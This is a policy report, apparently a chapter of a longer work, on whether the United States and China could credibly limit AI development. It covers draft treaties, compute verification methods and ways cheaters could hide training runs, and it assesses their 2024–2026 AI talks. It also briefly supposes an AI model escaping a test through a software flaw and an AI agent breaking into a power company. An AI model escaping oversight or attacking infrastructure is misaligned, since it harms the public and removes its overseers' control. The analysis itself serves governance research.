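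China would find it harder than the United States to make a promise binding at home, because it has no independent legislature or press to punish a leader who breaks his word. Its leaders change less often, but so much depends on one man that a change of mind or a disputed succession could threaten the promise as much as an American election could. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but many American strategists still doubt that promise.

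Material guarantees depend less on a country's political system. Each country could keep some of its chips in neutral countries and lose them if it attacked. China has fewer chips, so depositing equal numbers would be a greater sacrifice for it, and it would probably prefer that each side deposit an equal share of its total. The United States would then have more at stake because it has more power to give up.

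The two governments would also have to agree on what the promises covered. A promise to respect sovereignty would raise the question of whether it applied to Taiwan. An American AI that accepted Beijing's claim to the island might refuse to help defend it. If the promise left Taiwan out, Chinese leaders might feel safer about their own survival but still be willing to fight over the island.

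## Could limits on AI development be verified?

The United States and China probably could not verify a limit on AI development today, but they might be able to verify one on large training runs after a few years of serious preparation. They can already find each other's biggest data centres, but they can't yet check what the chips inside are doing without exposing secrets that neither government would share. Limits on automated AI research would be harder to check, and limits on AI in weapons harder still.

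In most models of the race, a country willing to stop does so only if it is confident enough that its rival will stop too. Verification could provide some of that confidence even if neither government trusts the other.

### What could an agreement limit?

The simplest limit is on the compute used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, explains that an agreement could limit either the total number of arithmetic operations or the speed at which chips perform them. A cap on speed would in effect cap the size of chip clusters. Either way, inspectors would check chips, which are harder to hide than algorithms.

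Compute is only a proxy for danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the number of operations used to train it. An agreement might instead forbid the use of AI to automate AI research. Inspectors would then need to know how people were using finished models, and a model writing an ordinary program may look much like one writing code for its successor. Verifying a ban on military uses would require even more access, because each government would have to open its weapons and command systems to a rival.

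Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged how well countries could verify various agreements. They concluded that rules about computing in data centres are unverifiable now but could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. For rules about AI-enabled weapons, they expect verifiability to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". They assumed that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres, both of which would make verification harder. But they also assumed that governments want verification enough to build it.

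### A draft treaty

The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, who want a halt that could last for decades. Their draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 operations.

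These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level they considered dangerous because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

Under the proposed treaty, owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models. The treaty would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods, faster AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored facilities.

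The clause on surprise inspections would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of its own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours of a demand from the treaty's Executive Council, but the council acts only by consensus, and those two countries are its first two members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. If either country used its veto, the other could still treat that as a sign of cheating.

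Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation. This is close to MAIM, but with rules and the earlier red line that Abecassis wanted. The draft can't remove the main danger, though, because a nuclear power might break its promise if its data centres were bombed.

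A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. The remaining members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. A small country might accept these terms, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its chip industry in order to leave. The drafters also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

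### How hard would it be to hide a training run?

A high-end AI chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a cluster of 1,000 would take about 29 days to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. The table gives the time for clusters of other sizes and how easily Scher and colleagues think investigators could find them.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
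|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | Legal without monitoring |

Clusters of about 100 to 1,000 chips are the main worry, since they are small enough to hide and fast enough to break the limit within a year. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, which requires power lines that satellites can see, but a thousand draw only 0.7 megawatts. Below that size, investigators would have to rely mostly on sales records, inspections and informers. The sales records have large gaps, because smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips, though many of them may be in known data centres.

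Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which cuts the time needed to break the limit to 11.7 days for 1,000 chips and two years for 16. They would register all clusters above 1,000 chips by the tenth day of the treaty, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. By their figures, a cluster of 100 chips would need 117 days to break the limit, so if the search ran three weeks late, the cluster could do so before it was registered.

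Better algorithms would shorten these times further. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a result that now takes 1,000 chips 29 days would need only 333 chips running that long next year and 12 in four years, fewer than anyone would have to declare. If a research ban slowed the improvement to 1.7-fold a year, nearly eight years would pass before a 16-chip cluster could do the same. A single discovery could shorten that time, however. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress.

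The treaty's technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but it would eventually have to police ordinary computers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that any fixed limit on compute could hold indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI, giving people time to prepare defences before others could build similar systems. This seems more realistic than a halt of several decades, which would require an effective worldwide ban on ideas that a few people might develop on common hardware.

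Small clusters can also modify existing models. At the rate used in the table, 16 undeclared chips would exceed the lower limit on further training in about six months. Leading Chinese companies have published the weights of powerful models, so a cheat wouldn't need to train one from scratch.

### How could inspectors check what chips were doing?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a company's account of its computing is true, that the work it describes obeys the rules, that its known data centres aren't also doing something else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so if three of them would each catch 95% of violations and the fourth only 40%, a careful cheat faces a 40% risk of being caught.

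One proposal has six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. The overall chance would be lower if one way of evading detection could defeat several layers, as a secret site run by a few loyal people might.

| Method | What it could detect | What the inspector learns | Readiness |
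|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips diverted to hidden clusters | Where chips are and who owns them | Feasible for new chips, hard for old ones |
| Security features inside chips | Forbidden code, data or training | Possibly only whether the work passed a test | Some features exist, but hackers can probably defeat them |
| Taps on data-centre networks | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Possibly everything, unless the device limits what gets out | Design stage |
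| Power meters, with re-running of declared work | False declarations and large amounts of undeclared work | Power use, plus samples of code and data in a secure facility | Parts exist, but the methods need more research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Answers to agreed questions, with some risk of leaks | Available now, reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Large sites, suspicious purchases, secret projects | Whatever the spies find | Already in use |

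**Tracking chips** is easiest at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that a random sample was still in the declared data centres. They would have to do the same for chips made by China's own industry. Leaving out consumer graphics cards, as *How to Catch a GPU* does, would create another gap. Harack and colleagues say the best of these cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

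A complete register of data centres would also be a useful list of targets. Baker and colleagues think this is tolerable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

**Security features inside chips** could provide the most exact evidence. A chip could block unapproved system software, and the approved software could sign a record of the code and data used in each job. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a test together without showing each other their data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in such features in 2024 across its own and AMD's products. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

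Prototypes from 2026 are far from what a treaty would need. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that produces signed training records and checks them for tampering, but it handles only small jobs using tables and images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model as still needing research and development. Nobody has built a prototype of a more ambitious scheme, in which chips would start a training run only after several governments approved it. Its designers would also have to decide what happens if one government doesn't respond.

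**Network taps** are separate devices that would record data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the owner had declared. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the most thorough taps, which would require changes to proprietary hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. Engineers would still have to build the device and test it against skilled hackers, and it would not find hidden clusters.

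**Power meters** can reveal that chips are doing more computation than their owner reports, but in a large data centre even a small measurement error could hide a violation. If the meters were accurate to within 5%, the owner of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in six days. With 1% accuracy, it would take 29 days. Meters are therefore better suited to detecting the enormous training runs of leading companies than to enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's.

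Inspectors could also re-run random parts of a declared job and check whether the results match. Suppose a company divides a training run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 100 of them. If inspectors re-ran 300 segments at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the false ones, using 3% of the original computation. A company might still forge records that pass this test, so Baker and colleagues call for further ways to detect forgeries.

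**Whistleblowers and interviews** need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and a secret project would also need builders and technicians. If each of 300 people independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did. If AI allowed 30 people to do the work, that chance would fall to 14%. A government could also choose people it trusted and watch their families. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum, but Chinese engineers would probably face greater dangers than American ones.

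**National intelligence gathering** doesn't need the other country's permission, so it is the best way to check for hidden sites. It is much less reliable for tracking what a known data centre does each day. The other country can also mistake it for sabotage, unlike treaty inspections.

### Keeping secrets from the inspector

Most of these methods would expose model weights, algorithms or military work if inspectors could simply look. Harack and colleagues propose that the two countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, which neither could use to see the other's data. It would work as follows:

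1. When a Chinese data centre ran a job, verified hardware would produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that fixes exactly what data the job used without revealing it.
2. China would later send the data, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitment, so China could not substitute something harmless.
4. They would then run American tests on the data, without showing the tests to China or the data to the United States.
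5. Only the result would leave the building.

Such tools might even allow inspectors to check sensitive work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that the tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. But each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a weakness in the building's hardware or software, and both have very good hackers. Both governments would probably want to start with less valuable secrets.

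The same system might help enforce a limit on automated research, which is becoming the more urgent problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously speed up AI development much, so their treaty focuses on preventing new training. They warned that if AI could automate a substantial part of that development, a treaty would also have to control how people used finished models. That condition has largely been met, because AI companies now rely on their models for a large share of their research.

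Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between chips. Training by the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the chips could still serve customers. But they could also run thousands of automated researchers. To detect this, inspectors would have to sample what the models were doing and decide which coding or mathematics counted as AI research.

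### What do nuclear inspections show?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that large-scale continuous monitoring is practical. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals that reveal whether anyone has moved or opened something. Nvidia was expected to ship up to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. Fitting a power meter to each chip would be a huge undertaking, but fitting one to each rack would take about 28,000 meters if every rack held 72 chips, as some newer racks do. The world now has many more AI chips, but the number of meters needed would still not be impractical.

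Uranium is easier to monitor than computing. It is radioactive, inspectors can weigh it, and a country can't copy it. Enriching it for a bomb also requires recognisable equipment. A chip looks the same whether or not it has trained a forbidden model, and the model may fit on a few disks. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how a data centre's chips had been used over time, as well as what was in the building.

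The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the great powers press them to comply. The American–Soviet arms treaties are a closer parallel to an AI agreement between two superpowers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could spend 13 years outside certain former missile factories, weighing lorries and sometimes X-raying them. They didn't have to go inside, because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure little more than its electricity use, heat and network traffic. The later START treaty went further by requiring each side to share most of the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which is more like handing over records of a training run.

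Nuclear inspectors have also missed violations, such as Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 war. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material, and national intelligence agencies have often told it where to look. An AI agreement would probably need the same combination of inspection powers and national intelligence from the start.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

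In their 2023 article "Dual Use Deception", the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that whether arms control works for a technology depends on how easily an outsider can tell its civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Almost every technology has both kinds of use, they write, so this alone doesn't prevent agreement.

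When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors must look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also used everywhere, close inspection reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement. A country then has to choose between inspections too weak to catch cheating and inspections that help a rival spy on it. By this reasoning, long-range missiles are fairly easy to control because they look like weapons and have few other uses, while AI is close to the worst case because the same models and data centres can serve both civilians and armies.

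The collection by Kreps and colleagues expresses doubt that traditional arms control suits AGI, and includes the idea of an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. A cartel is a group of suppliers that agree on what to sell and to whom. In an AI cartel, the few countries and companies that control advanced chips and models could, for instance, keep civilian data centres separate from military ones and supply only customers who accepted monitoring. An unusual purchase or an unmarked data centre would then be more suspicious.

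One advantage of a cartel is that its members profit by keeping a valuable market to themselves. It would work best against third countries and terrorists. The United States and China would find it harder to separate their own military AI from civilian AI, because both armies want the best commercial models. Published model weights weaken a cartel, since a supplier can't withhold something that anyone can download. Countries left out might see the cartel as a monopoly shared by two superpowers and build up their own chip industries to escape it.

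If the methods in Harack's neutral data centre let computers check the relevant facts without showing anyone the rest, inspections could be thorough without being so useful for espionage. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is therefore a reason both to invest in that technology and to expect little from an agreement that began without it.

### Would anyone detect cheating in time?

Aschenbrenner expects any agreement to fail because countries would be tempted to break it and race ahead. Supporters can reply that inspectors only have to detect a dangerous violation early enough for other countries to respond, not prevent every violation.

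A model could exceed the treaty's limit and still be far from superintelligence, since dozens had already passed 10^24 operations by 2025. If a dangerous system took 10^27 operations, a figure used here only for illustration, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 79 years to train it. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would need more than nine months, during which its power supply would probably reveal it. If discovering the cluster took a month, arguing about it ten days and responding another three weeks, the whole process would take about two months, well short of the time needed for training.

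A government that openly expelled the inspectors would be far more dangerous. With a million declared chips, it could reach 10^27 operations in 29 days. Everyone would know at once, but that would only cut the time needed for discovery, argument and response from two months to one. MIRI's treaty lets companies keep their chips, which makes it more acceptable but also makes breakout fast. If countries destroyed their chips and chip factories, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

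Governments could lengthen breakout time without going that far. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's council cap the number of AI chips made each year. They also mention keeping important data centres in third countries and installing switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. A shutdown switch might protect an agreement very well, but a country could also use it as a weapon in a dispute over Taiwan, and hackers would try to take control of it.

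If one country cheated, the other could respond by resuming AI development instead of attacking. A country that secretly used 10% of its compute for 90 days would gain about nine days of full-speed progress, assuming that progress is proportional to compute. That would be a small gain for wrecking the agreement, unless nine days could decide the outcome of an intelligence explosion. An agreement would be most stable if it stopped both countries well before an intelligence explosion could begin. It would be less stable if secret research let the cheating country train much better models with the same compute.

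NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat", and contrasts this with the rule of law in the United States and its allies. If this is right, it is a strong reason to reject an agreement based on promises, such as the voluntary first stage of MIRI's plan, but a weaker reason to reject one under which the United States could detect cheating and resume work within weeks.

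Even an early warning is useless if nobody acts on it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the warning did not stop the country from conducting its first nuclear test 14 years later. The United States and China would find each other even harder to coerce than North Korea. Their most believable threat would be to restart the race, which would deter a government that feared the race but not one that expected to win it.

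## What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials say the two countries also agreed at a November meeting to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the official Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention this. Neither government has agreed to limit its AI development or to let the other inspect it.

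These steps could help prevent a war that begins with a mistake, but they would do much less to stop a government from attacking deliberately because it feared its rival was about to pull far ahead.

| Meeting | Both sides reported | Only the American side reported | Only the Chinese side reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | | |
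| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments would work together on AI in some form | They would set up a "protocol" for AI safety | The leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | The leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | AI must stay under human control, and the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse |
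| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | They agreed on "joint guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions | Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for permanent human control of AI |

### A first agreement and a channel that lapsed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

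The Lima statement would still allow an AI to track incoming missiles, choose targets and advise a president, as long as a person made the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments probably found it easy to accept, since neither had announced plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither can check whether the other is complying. But a later leader who wanted to automate the decision would at least have to abandon a public commitment.

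The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025. The Asia Society blames this mainly on how the channel was staffed.

### What did the leaders agree in Beijing and Washington?

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he thought they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. A few days after the summit, however, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue about AI between their governments, as reported in Xinhua's *China,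 U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

That dialogue began in September as part of trade talks. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent explained that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

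Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American text announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments but uses the term "AI" throughout. It adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the work on military communications to both governments.

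The American name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the dialogue may have little to do with AI that far exceeds human abilities. The White House said that Xi had accepted the new term, but Chinese officials have kept using "artificial intelligence".

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged officials to use the September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The commitments the two governments announced include neither step and don't address the pace of AI development.

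### What happened in Shenzhen?

In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump later spoke of "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described them more modestly. It is unclear what the guardrails are. Trump also said they had discussed superintelligence, but he didn't define it, and given his usual vocabulary he may simply have meant AI.

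The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. Xi said that the two countries "should" coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not report that Trump agreed.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

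A rule about "any military decisions" would forbid a warship's defences from automatically shooting down an incoming missile, whereas a rule about launching major operations would allow it. The narrower rule would also allow the sort of automated clash at sea that could start a war before either government had decided to fight.

Beijing may have accepted one of these versions in private but chosen not to publish it. Or Bessent may have presented Xi's general remarks about human control as a firmer promise than Xi intended. Until China confirms the reported commitment, it is weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima statement.

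It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. The next exchange was promised "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month and did not report that it had happened. American officials could perhaps count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but that conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which would have left little time to work out how a warning system should operate.

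### What can a warning channel achieve?

Erica Lonergan treats these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding ways for rivals to communicate and be more open with each other. Unlike arms control, they don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they include no way to verify or enforce compliance. By that standard, the incident channel is worthwhile if it would make an accidental war less likely, even though it leaves both countries free to build superintelligence.

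Similar measures helped during the Cold War. In the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode an important message from Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the crisis. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate. He used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was joining the war.

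In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. A year later, they agreed on rules for their warships, which had been harassing each other at sea. Captains had to keep a safe distance and stop staging mock attacks, and naval officers met every year to go over complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, even though neither navy gave up any ships.

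The naval agreement worked partly because both navies wanted to avoid collisions. It was less useful when one government wanted a confrontation, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail there.

The United States and China have a poorer record with such channels. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials by phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat military contact as a favour it can withdraw when it is angry, which is when a warning channel is most needed. The planned military memorandum could therefore be as valuable as the AI channel, if Chinese officers have permission to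 answer.

### Why are AI incidents harder to report?

Governments have no agreed definition of an AI incident, though they can generally recognise a nuclear explosion or a collision at sea. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, described the work planned for the US–China AI dialogue in November. Officials would first have to decide what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour by a model is a serious loss of control. They would then have to agree which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country failed to report one.

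None of this was public by the eve of the Shenzhen summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A government may also be slow to learn of an incident, because the first people to notice will usually work for a private company. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du explain in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the company might keep quiet because reporting a failure, though it makes everyone safer, embarrasses the company and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. Governments have the same problem. If an American model escaped from a test by exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full warning would reveal to Beijing both the flaw and what the model could do.

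The Soviet Union couldn't keep the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 secret because the wind carried radiation abroad. Swedish workers detected it two days later, before Moscow had admitted the accident. An AI model that escapes inside a company's own network leaves no such trace for foreigners to find, so the company's government has a better chance of hiding the escape.

The other side may not believe even a prompt warning. Suppose a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American power company, and officials in Washington think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also that Beijing would send an alert after 80% of accidents, but would falsely report an accident after only 20% of attacks. An alert would then lower the chance that the break-in was an attack from 50% to 20%, which might be enough to prevent retaliation. If Beijing would send a false alert after 60% of attacks, the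 chance would fall only to 43%.

The absence of an alert would also be evidence of an attack. In the first case, it would raise the probability of one to 80%. A working channel could therefore make an innocent government look guilty if a company had told it nothing or an official was waiting for permission to send an alert. The two countries could reduce this danger by allowing early alerts with few details, and by practising with harmless false alarms so that each learned how long the other normally took to respond.

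Zhang and Du suggest that both countries might agree on the narrow goal of containing AI-driven cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and other countries. The United States would not have to trust China, share its best models or slow down. This seems a sensible place to start, because a self-spreading attack could hurt both countries no matter who released it. An agreement would be much harder to extend to a secret intelligence explosion inside a data centre, because the government that reported it would be giving away its lead.

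### Will the talks lead to anything more?

On a hopeful reading, the two governments have created habits and offices they can build on. The analysts quoted by CBS News saw no major breakthrough in Washington, but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The two leaders now meet often, and Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. The *Qiushi* warning suggests that at least some people in the Party think the danger is serious. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps says both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, though their competition makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

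The skeptical reading is based on that competition. After agreeing to the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration also opposes global rules. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

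China wants almost the opposite. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry welcomed further talks with Washington but said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI just before the Shenzhen summit, the ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). A loose bilateral arrangement may be about all that suits both governments, since it would recognize Beijing as an equal without subjecting Washington to an international regulator.

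Chips are the most immediate source of friction. The curbs that Washington imposed three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen also cover AI chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said afterwards that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that he wants their help in managing the risks of AI competition while he ensures that China loses.

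Bessent said in May that Washington can talk about safety because it is in the lead, which suggests it may be less willing to talk if China catches up. If the United States pulled further ahead, China would face the commitment problem, which an incident channel doesn't solve. The channel could still help in a crisis, when leaders who already feared each other's intentions might learn that a particular attack was an accident.

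The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a new administration could easily let these talks lapse, as happened with the Geneva channel. The trade truce that has helped keep relations calm runs only until 10 January 2027.

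Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Publishing a definition of an AI incident and naming the offices that would send and receive alerts would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control. Chinese confirmation of Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed about military decisions would be stronger evidence still.
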